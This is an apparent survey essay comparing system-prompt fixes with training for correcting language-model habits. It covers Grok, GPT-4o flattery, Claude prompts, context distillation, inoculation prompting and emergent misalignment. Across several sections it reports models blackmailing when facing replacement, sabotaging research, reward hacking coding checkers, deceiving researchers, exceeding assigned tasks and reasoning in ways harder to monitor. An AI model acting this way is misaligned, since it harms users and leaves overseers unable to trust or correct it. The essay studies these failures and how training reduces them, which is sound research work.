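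When the Llama model was trained with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", it mentioned goblins in 60.1% of answers with that prompt and 50.5% of answers with other prompts. When it was trained with the first sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the habit was mostly limited to that prompt, with a rate 61.9 percentage points higher than the average with others.

How far the habit spread to other prompts depended heavily on earlier training, which may explain the apparent conflict with OpenAI's experience. Averaged over three training prompts, the models mentioned goblins in 63.8% of answers with the training prompt and 0.4% with others. The researchers then repeated the experiment with models that had first learned the habit without any system prompt. These models already mentioned goblins in 46.4% of answers under other prompts, and training under one specific prompt raised that rate to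 68.0%. Reused answers in OpenAI's fine-tuning data may have had the same effect as that first stage. The comparison is loose, because the small models learned from examples rather than rewards.

Zhao and colleagues propose that models have a default persona that influences their behaviour under every prompt. They think that training a habit under a prompt that produces a persona close to the default changes the default too, so the habit spreads to other prompts. To test this, they measured how far each training prompt moved a model's internal state from its state with no system prompt. Across four habits and 15 training prompts, habits tended to spread less when the prompt moved the state further, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

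Behaviour rewarded in training can also persist under a prompt that forbids it. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B on programming problems whose checker it could fool, with a prompt describing an expert programmer. The model then cheated in 49.8% of answers with that prompt and in 53.6% with a prompt that told it not to. When the researchers added a training penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour when there was no system prompt, cheating fell to at most 0.2% under all four test prompts, and most of the gain in accuracy remained. In the goblin experiments, a similar penalty cut Llama's goblin mentions under other prompts from 50.5% to 6.1%, without reducing them under the training prompt.

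One of these goblin tests included Codex's ban on creatures among its prompts. But the paper reports only an average over all the prompts, so it doesn't show how well the ban worked either.

### Grok's politics

Elon Musk's company xAI wanted to change the political slant of Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. Musk repeatedly complained in 2025 that Grok's answers were too progressive, and he blamed the training data. Axios' *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale* quotes him as saying there was "far too much garbage in any foundation model trained on uncorrected data". (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that chatbots are built on.) He planned to have Grok rewrite the whole body of human knowledge and then retrain Grok on the result.

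Over the 4 July weekend, xAI added two instructions to Grok's prompt (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). One told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and the other told it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler in public posts and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI temporarily took it offline.

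Accounts of the cause differ. Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", and later, according to PC Gamer, blamed "a system prompt regression". After an investigation, xAI blamed a software update on the night of July 7 that had accidentally added old instructions. The July 4 edits may therefore not have been the whole cause, or even the main one. But a request for politically incorrect claims could easily have had this side effect. It makes the model more likely to imitate a certain kind of speaker, and Grok's training data included posts from X, where some such speakers are antisemitic.

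Grok had also followed earlier edits too readily. In February, an employee told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation, and it did so until users noticed. In May, a change that xAI called unauthorised led Grok to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to a question about a baseball player's pay.

A different problem appeared in Grok 4, which replaced Grok 3 on 9 July. When a user asked which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine, the model searched X for Musk's posts on the subject. Its official system prompt had no instruction to do this, but it did include an instruction to find sources representing all parties on contentious topics, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). Changing "Who do you support" to "Who should one support" in the question produced a longer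 answer with a range of sources.

xAI explained that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, but that it was made by xAI, and so looked for what the company or Musk had said. By 13 July, a note in the system prompt described this as undesirable and added that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". Two days later the company added a line requiring answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis". Willison (2025) found another new instruction, which told Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity. This was because the model had looked up its surname and found the MechaHitler meme. The developers later had to add "even when asked".

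It isn't clear what happened to the fix to the model. In November 2025, the Daily Dot reported that Grok was again favouring Musk, picking him as a quarterback and as the winner of a fight with Mike Tyson. The cause is unknown, and the model or its prompt could have changed since July, so this doesn't prove that the July instruction failed.

The New York Times ran something close to a controlled test of Grok's politics. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that the newspaper put 41 political questions to Grok through its API, each time with a system prompt that xAI had used on a particular date. Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016 when given the prompt from 16 May, but said that data suggested the left had been when given the one from 6 July.

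By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the passage quoted by FlowingData (2025). A version for businesses without these instructions gave much more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. If the underlying model was the same each time, the prompts caused these differences. Their effects were large but imprecise, like those of the requests for difficult text that also made it formal.

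One commenter in an online discussion of Grok 3 doubted that Musk's repeated complaints meant training had made Grok's politics hard to change. The commenter argued that xAI had probably not tried, since it is easy to get a chatbot to play a Republican. The commenter suggested that Musk may have assumed other companies had deliberately trained their models to be progressive, and that Grok would turn out differently if xAI didn't, but admitted having no specific evidence.

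Some evidence goes against this view. In February 2025 Business Insider described a training document for the xAI "tutors" who rated Grok's answers. The document said that the answer to whether white people can experience racism should be "a hard yes", and marked a response about the effect of racism on marginalised groups as a violation. So xAI was at least trying to influence Grok's politics through human ratings. Nobody outside the company knows how much those ratings affected the weights, so the case is weak evidence of how well a determined attempt at training would have worked.

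### GPT-4o's flattery

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, flatter users. Willison quotes an answer that called part of a plan to sell excrement "pure genius". OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the updated model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

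The company attributes this to several changes in training that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so this reward probably favoured flattery. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting it.

The prompt may also have contributed. Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI wrote that the company had "originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects", in a post quoted in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025). That prompt, which a hacker had extracted from the model, included the instruction "Try to match the user's vibe". OpenAI didn't confirm that removing this line was part of the fix, and its longer account doesn't list the original prompt among the causes.

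OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The company therefore relied on the new prompt alone for less than a day, and published no figures on how much the prompt helped.

OpenAI also had no pre-release test for sycophancy. The update's results on standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway, a decision it later called wrong.

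The rewards had pushed the model away from a rule that OpenAI had already written down. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, has an entire section against sycophancy. OpenAI trained GPT-5 against sycophancy directly, reasoning that system prompts are easy to modify but affect outputs less than post-training does. It lists the reduction in sycophancy among GPT-5's main advances.

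### Corrections in Claude's prompts

Anthropic's published system prompts cover many more corrections, in less detail. Willison wrote in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (2025) that a system prompt can often be read as a list of things the model did before it was told not to. Comparing the prompts for successive models shows when Anthropic added or removed such instructions.

Claude 3.7's prompt included an instruction to count letters step by step. Anthropic removed that instruction from Claude 4's prompt, and the new model still counted the r's in "strawberry" correctly when a user tried it. The new prompt included an instruction not to begin by praising the user's question, perhaps in response to the GPT-4o sycophancy episode a month earlier.

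The system prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 told the model to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, found in April 2026 that this line was missing from the Opus 4.7 prompt, and he presumed that the new model no longer had the habit. But the ban returned in September in the prompt for Claude Fable 5.1, with an explanation that such words come across as disingenuous. Even if Anthropic had trained the habit out of Opus 4.7, Fable 5.1 still needed the instruction.

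Opus 4.6's prompt also included the statement that Donald Trump was the current president. Without it, the model tended to deny this, because its training data ended too early and included his false claim to have won the 2020 election. Opus 4.7 was trained on more recent data, and the line was deleted from its prompt. This is the clearest example of training replacing an instruction, although teaching a model a new fact is probably easier than removing a habit.

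The prompt for Claude Code also became shorter. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) counts 26 lines removed and 7 added for the release with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and suggests that training had made some of the old fixes unnecessary. Willison later noted an 80% reduction in the prompt's size and a warning that lists of prohibitions can worsen the latest models' results.

The prompts don't show how often the models misbehaved with or without each line, and not every new line corrects a bad habit. Fable 5.1's prompt gained a long section against reproducing song lyrics within days of news that music publishers were suing Anthropic, and Willison doubted that this was a coincidence. A deleted line may have been ineffective or harmful, or Anthropic may have moved it to one of the blocks it doesn't publish.

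### Separating the prompt from the model

Measuring how much a prompt correction contributes would require testing the old and new models both with and without it. None of these companies has published all four results. The New York Times changed only Grok's prompt. Anthropic's line-by-line test of Claude Code's prompt also changed only the wording, and it showed the harm a correction did rather than its benefit. OpenAI measured how often different models mentioned goblins, but did not compare them with and without the ban.

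User complaints can't fill this gap. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research and public discussion up to October 2026 and found few comparable measurements for the newest models. Many of the collected posts left out the prompt or the exact model. Even a model's name may not identify the version. In September 2026, the Chinese company Xiaomi replaced MiMo-V2.6-Pro with a less repetitive version under the same name. A user who noticed the improvement could easily have attributed it to a new prompt.

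Counting how often a banned word appears isn't enough either, because, as Wu and colleagues point out, a ban can change a model's vocabulary without changing its judgements. Claude could stop writing "honestly" and still oversell its answers using different words, and GPT-4o could have stopped calling bad plans "genius" while still recommending them.

The companies' explanations deserve some weight because only the companies can inspect the rewards and training data. OpenAI's account of the goblins is the most convincing, since OpenAI compared answers to the same problems and tracked goblin mentions with and without the Nerdy prompt. xAI gave much less evidence and blamed the Hitler posts on an accidental software update.

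These cases are also unlikely to be typical. Companies have little reason to publish an investigation when a prompt fixes a problem, but reporters will cover a chatbot that praises Hitler. The public record therefore probably makes prompt corrections look less reliable than they are.

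## Training the specification into the weights

A developer whose system prompt works well can try to train the model to behave the same way without it. Researchers call this context distillation. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) proposed it because a long prompt takes up part of the model's limited input space and requires extra computation every time the model runs.

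Fine-tuning a model on the words of the prompt makes it more likely to write text like the prompt, whereas prompting has the model write what should come after the prompt. A model fine-tuned on "answer in under 50 words" might get better at writing exam questions rather than at keeping its answers short.

### Distilling a prompt

Context distillation starts with two copies of one model. The teacher receives the developer's prompt t and a user's request x, while the student receives only x. Training adjusts the student until its answers have about the same probabilities as the teacher's. *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens* (2023) gives the quantity to minimise as

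Eₓ [ D( p(y | t, x) ‖ q(y | x) ) ],

where p is the teacher's probability for an answer y, q is the student's, and Eₓ is the average over requests. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(p/q) over the answers the teacher would give. It is zero if the two copies agree exactly.

Suppose the prompt sets a word limit and, at some point in an answer, the teacher assigns an 80% probability to the token that ends its turn. The student, which doesn't see the prompt, assigns that token 10%. If we treat all other tokens as a single alternative, the divergence is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.9) ≈ 1.36. If training raises the student's probability to 70%, the divergence falls to about 0.03.

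The student can also learn to answer without writing out the steps. In *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022), the teacher works through a problem in writing before answering, and the student trains on only the final answer.

A student that learns only from the teacher's answers gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. So in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026), the student writes the answers itself, without the prompt, and the teacher assigns probabilities to every token. If the student's answer runs to eighty words, the student learns what the teacher would do at that point, which the teacher's own short answers would rarely reach. This version minimises the reverse divergence, D(q ‖ p), which is large when the student favours tokens to which the teacher assigns low probability. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) averages this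 divergence over all the tokens in an answer.

Distillation copies a prompt's faults along with its benefits. If Anthropic had distilled the word limit in Claude Code's prompt, the weaker coding would probably have come with it, and the company could not have fixed that four days later by deleting a line. The student also can't learn more than the prompt could get out of the teacher, so distillation, unlike other kinds of training, has the same limits as prompting on mixed behaviours and new tasks.

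### From rules to reasons

Anthropic and OpenAI have used related methods to train models on longer specifications. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a list of written principles, and trains on the rewritten versions. A model also judges which of two answers fits the principles better, and these judgements supply rewards for reinforcement learning. Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI described in 2024, is close to context distillation with a quality filter. A model writes its reasoning and answer with the relevant safety policy in the prompt. The developers keep the good examples, remove the policy from the prompts and train on what remains of those examples, so that the model learns to recall the rules without being shown them.

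In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for the kind of training data that would best stop the blackmail Anthropic had found in 2025 when models faced replacement in a simulated workplace. Their main measure is the average rate of misbehavior across three fictional situations, in which a model can blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time.

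Researchers first trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of dilemmas similar to those it was tested on. The assistant passed up the unethical option in every transcript, but this training lowered the rate of unethical choices only to 15%. The researchers then generated new answers with extra instructions in the system prompt, such as to be open about uncertainty and to argue against an unjust rule while leaving the decision to humans. They removed these instructions before training. The new answers more often explained why the assistant was behaving well, and training on them lowered the rate to about 3%.

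| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, with good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, with good actions and reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last row shows the result of training on ordinary chats. In these chats the user, rather than the AI, could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or evading oversight, and the assistant gives careful advice. Training on this small dataset worked as well on the tests as training on one 28 times its size that closely resembled them. It also gave the best overall result on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour.

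The advice format alone wasn't enough, though. In the last step of making the dataset, Claude rewrote every answer while consulting the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this step, the rate was 19%, barely better than with no extra training, so most of the gain came from the quality of the answers. Kutasov and colleagues credit the reasons the answers give, which is plausible, but rewriting could have improved the answers in other ways too.

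Training on dilemmas like the tests also makes the tests less informative, much as pasting the test conversations into a prompt would. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained this way, almost never resorted to blackmail in the evaluation, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training.

### Documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues also trained base models on documents about the constitution and fictional stories of AIs behaving well, then gave them a short stage of chat training. The stories did not target blackmail, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations. With a large set of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

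Their explanation resembles the Bayesian account. Claude 4's safety training consisted mostly of chats without tools, so it gave the model little guidance on how to act as an autonomous agent. The model fell back on its prior from pretraining, in which a dilemma like this looks like the start of a drama, and AIs in dramas often behave badly. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as we would expect if safety training had tied good behaviour to the Claude character. Training on new documents and stories changes the prior.

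Training on documents taught the model the contents of the constitution better than training on chats containing the same information. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that a model has already learned to take in facts from documents, whereas chats full of unfamiliar claims may teach it that the assistant makes things up. After the training, the model still gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what "you" believe, an inconsistency present even in Opus 4.5.

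In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a specification before fine-tuning them. They found that the same fine-tuning could produce different values depending on which specification the documents discussed, which is further evidence that the prior matters.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging early results. Training a model on documents about misaligned AI made it behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after training for reasoning. The effect also didn't carry over to more realistic tests of chats and agents, where models trained on documents about aligned AI scored about the same as models trained on documents about misaligned AI.

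The improvements in Kutasov and colleagues' experiments did survive reinforcement learning, but their tasks targeted harmlessness, which is an easier test than training for reasoning. The two companies also used different documents and models, so both results could be right.

Lindsey (2026), an Anthropic researcher, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update was written in December, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, and covers later models.

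### Narrow training with wide effects

The effects of training can also spread much further than a developer wants. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on coding requests to which the assistant always replied with insecure code, without being asked to and without warning the user. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

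The training data doesn't have to be harmful. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) produced a milder version of the effect by training a model to express unpopular tastes in art and music, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on popular tastes did not produce it.

A developer could try to remove the bad examples, but it is often hard to find them all, and sometimes the same examples teach a skill the developer wants. Inoculation prompting leaves the examples in place and changes the prompts that come before them:

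1. Take training examples that show both a wanted and an unwanted behaviour.
2. Add an instruction to each prompt that asks for the unwanted behaviour, and leave the answers unchanged.
3. Fine-tune the model in the usual way.
4. Use the finished model without the added instruction.

Tan and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on answers to school mathematics problems, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both habits. When every training example included the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered new questions in English, often in capitals. When the prompt was "You always capitalize your responses", it answered in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

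The method also works when the two behaviours occur in separate examples. After training on an even mixture of Spanish and French answers, the model used Spanish about 60% of the time. When only the Spanish training examples had the added instruction, the model reliably answered in French.

### Why asking for a behaviour can prevent it

Tan and colleagues' explanation is that a model learns less from text it already gives a high probability. The mathematics of training supports this. When training raises the log probability of a token, the push on that token's raw score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gave it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model gives a Spanish first word a probability of 0.01 after a question in English, so the push is 0.99. If the system prompt asks for Spanish and raises the probability to 0.98, the push falls to 0.02,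 about a fiftieth as large. Capital letters still have a low probability, so the model learns to use them.

If this is right, an instruction should work only if it makes the unwanted behaviour more likely. Tan and colleagues found that a prompt describing subtle errors in code prevented emergent misalignment, while a similarly worded prompt that didn't mention errors had no such effect. In another test, they trained a small model to speak Spanish whenever its system prompt was "You are Bob." That sentence then worked as an inoculation against Spanish. Inoculation was less effective in a matching test that paired "You are Alice." with writing in capital letters.

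Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on well-behaved answers that followed a system prompt telling it to stop at nothing to achieve its goals. This reduced misbehaviour more than training without such a prompt, presumably because a good answer is more surprising after that prompt and so changes the weights more.

Tan and colleagues tried to prevent emergent misalignment by training models with the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in the prompt. This removed almost all of the wider misbehaviour caused by three datasets, which contained insecure code, reward hacking and odd tastes. The models still learned the narrow behaviour in each dataset, so the one trained on insecure code still wrote it. A developer who wanted secure code would need a different instruction or better data.

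### Inoculation against cheating

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method in *Inoculation Prompting* on cheating and other faults that come from poor training signals. They trained the Qwen 2 7B base model on programming answers that passed the visible test by returning its expected value. Each prompt asked for this cheating, for example by requesting a program that handled only the visible test. The trained model wrote more correct programs and cheated less than one trained without the instruction. With two of the four instructions they tried, it did better than before training, although every training example was a cheat. It had probably learned Python syntax from the bad answers, as well as how to follow a request.

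They got similar benefits in three other settings:

- A Llama model learned to score restaurant reviews from data in which only reviews that mentioned ambience were positive. The best instruction recovered most of the accuracy that this false pattern had cost.
- A Gemma model learned to solve mathematics problems from chats in which the user was always right. Telling it during training that the user was right made it less likely to agree with wrong answers later.
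- A Qwen model learned to argue from persuasive but abusive Reddit replies. Asking for a mean response during training made its later replies less abusive.

The exact wording of the instruction matters. In the mathematics setting, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". Wichers and colleagues suggest trying candidate instructions on the model before training and choosing the one that produces the most bad behaviour. The amount of bad behaviour an instruction produced correlated with how well it inoculated, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. The test didn't help with the Qwen programming model, because a base model doesn't follow instructions and none of the candidates made it cheat.

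The drawbacks they measured were small. Adding the instructions to data without any bad behaviour did not significantly harm the skill being taught, but it made the model trained on Reddit replies worse at following other instructions. Tan and colleagues also found that inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish made it learn to write in capital letters less well, for reasons they couldn't explain.

Both groups used fixed example answers. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic extended the method to reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own answers. Their model learned to cheat on coding tasks taken from the company's real training, then misbehaved more widely, including by attempting sabotage. Inoculating the model by telling it during training that reward hacking was acceptable prevented much of the wider misbehaviour, although the model still learned to cheat. According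 to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic has used the method in training its production models.

### Misbehaviour that needs a cue

An inoculated model has still seen thousands of examples of bad behaviour, each following a particular kind of prompt. Dubiński and colleagues found that a similar prompt can bring the behaviour back, and sometimes so can a harmless prompt or one with the opposite meaning. They call this conditional misalignment. It was less common, but still occurred, when the training answers came from the model itself or included reasoning, which is closer to how companies do reinforcement learning.

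Diluting bad data has the same weakness. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to their standard questions. When they changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

They also trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Even with 90% insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. But when it was told in a system prompt to answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the training data, the rate was 22.3% with only 20% insecure code.

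*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented token as the cue because real users would be unlikely to type it. Every system prompt that contained the token increased misalignment. Negating the prompt or replacing the token with ordinary English synonyms often still brought out bad behaviour, but how strongly varied widely between training runs.

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes a possible fix. The researchers collect a model's answers without the inoculation prompt, then train the model to give the same answers when the prompt is present. This reverses context distillation, in which the teacher is the one that sees the prompt.

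These rates come from deliberately bad datasets, and inoculation usually made misbehaviour rarer even when the cue was present. In practice, though, a model's developer doesn't write every system prompt. Another company could include a harmless sentence that happens to resemble the cue, and the developer wouldn't find the problem with its standard tests.

### The reward as a proxy

Inoculation deals with bad examples the developer knows about. In reinforcement learning, the reward itself can reinforce the wrong behaviour, as it did with OpenAI's goblins. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in 2022. Because human ratings are expensive, they used one large reward model in place of human preferences and trained other reward models on its ratings. They then optimised a language model against one of these smaller substitutes and tracked the scores the large reward model gave its outputs,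 which rose at first and later fell.

Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised model and the original. The gain in true score was close to

d(α − βd)

when software picked the highest-scoring of n answers, and close to

d(α − β ln d)

for reinforcement learning. The constants α and β depend on the imitation reward model, and larger ones delayed the decline.

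With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.3, the first formula peaks at d = α/(2β) ≈ 1.67, which corresponds to picking the best of about 43 answers. At twice that value of d, the gain in true quality falls to zero. As the number of answers grows past the peak, the chosen answer's proxy score keeps rising while its true quality declines. The usual penalty for moving far from the starting model limits d.

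More recent experiments have found other forms of the same weakness. Kutasov and colleagues got worse results when they filtered their 10,000 transcripts with the reward model from Claude's preference training than when they used a language-model judge. They think the reward model was a poor measure of good behaviour for an agent in a dilemma. They also don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that reward cheating.

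Redwood Research's April 2026 essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* blames current misbehaviour mostly on rewards for work that is hard to check. If a grader can't tell a finished job from one that only looks finished, training rewards both. The essay argues that character training and inoculation don't overcome this in practice, though one might have expected them to. This is an outside researcher's judgement, not a measurement, and the essay leaves open how much of the problem perfect rewards would remove.

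In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks.

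OpenAI had been training models to prioritize instructions by rank since at least 2024, but years of work did not guarantee that a new model would do it reliably. These reports don't give the cause, which could have been the rewards, the data or something else. Testing revealed the problem before release, which it had not done for GPT-4o's flattery.

### Ten failures that training reduced

The best recent evidence for training comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026). In the study, AI agents powered by Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train small open models out of ten failures, including deception, flattery, reward hacking and giving in to jailbreaks. Each agent proposed a method, trained a model with 2 to 7 billion weights for about 30 minutes on one chip, and received a score. The agents could not use a stronger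 model's answers as training data.

The score for each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that training achieved. If training raises a model from 0.6 to 0.9 out of 1, that share is 0.3/0.4 = 75%. The agents worked on three to five benchmarks per failure and tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. This makes it harder to succeed by exploiting a flaw in one benchmark. When the researchers used a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

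For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and reduced misbehaviour in almost all the simulated conversations tested. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, while human researchers closed 20%.

The comparison with people favors the AI methods. The 28 human researchers had up to eight hours each and couldn't revise an idea after seeing its score, while each winning AI method was the best of roughly 150. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that picking the highest of so many noisy scores inflates the winning score.

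The methods may also have made the models worse at following instructions. Scores on a test of written constraints fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, and the capabilities check could miss changes smaller than about 11 to 13 points. But if rises and falls were equally likely, all ten scores would fall only about once in a thousand times, assuming the tests were independent. They weren't fully independent, because they used the same 200 prompts. A developer who relies on system prompts would want to measure any decline more precisely.

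In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best set of about 2,400 examples gave the model a score of 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that audit, so the gap could be wider on other tests.

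These results are consistent with Lindsey's remark. Chen and colleagues chose failures that good benchmarks already measure, and they didn't test whether the improvements last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks. A company training a frontier model also has to deal with failures that nobody has thought to test for.

### Prompt and training compared

A prompt affects only the conversations that include it, but a developer can't easily predict how far the effects of training will spread. Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour in test dilemmas carried over too little to other situations. A model trained on insecure code, however, behaved worse almost everywhere. When good behaviour does carry over, training can improve a model even in products whose system prompts the developer has never seen, which a prompt can't do.

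Neither prompting nor training is precise. Asking a model for difficult text also makes the text formal, and training a model against jailbreaks may make it less likely to follow harmless rules. Inoculation gives developers some control over which of two behaviours a model learns, but small changes in wording can stop it from working.

Editing a prompt is still quicker than training, though training has become much faster for problems that software can score. Chen and colleagues' agents needed 6.4 hours on average to beat the best human idea, and access to the AI model cost about $4 an hour. A large company still has to retest its model after training, and should also retest after changing a prompt, as Anthropic learned from Claude Code.

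Training is harder to reverse than prompting. Dubiński and colleagues took models trained on insecure code and trained them on up to 10,000 further examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The models then passed the standard tests but still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the original coding data. A developer can avoid this problem by going back to earlier saved weights, but only if they notice the fault and know when it began.

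A trained specification is also harder to inspect than a prompt. Developers can publish the constitution and the documents they train on, but readers can't tell from these how much the model has learned. Reading a model's written reasoning helps, but may become less reliable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey's team is now working more on methods that examine a model's internal state directly.
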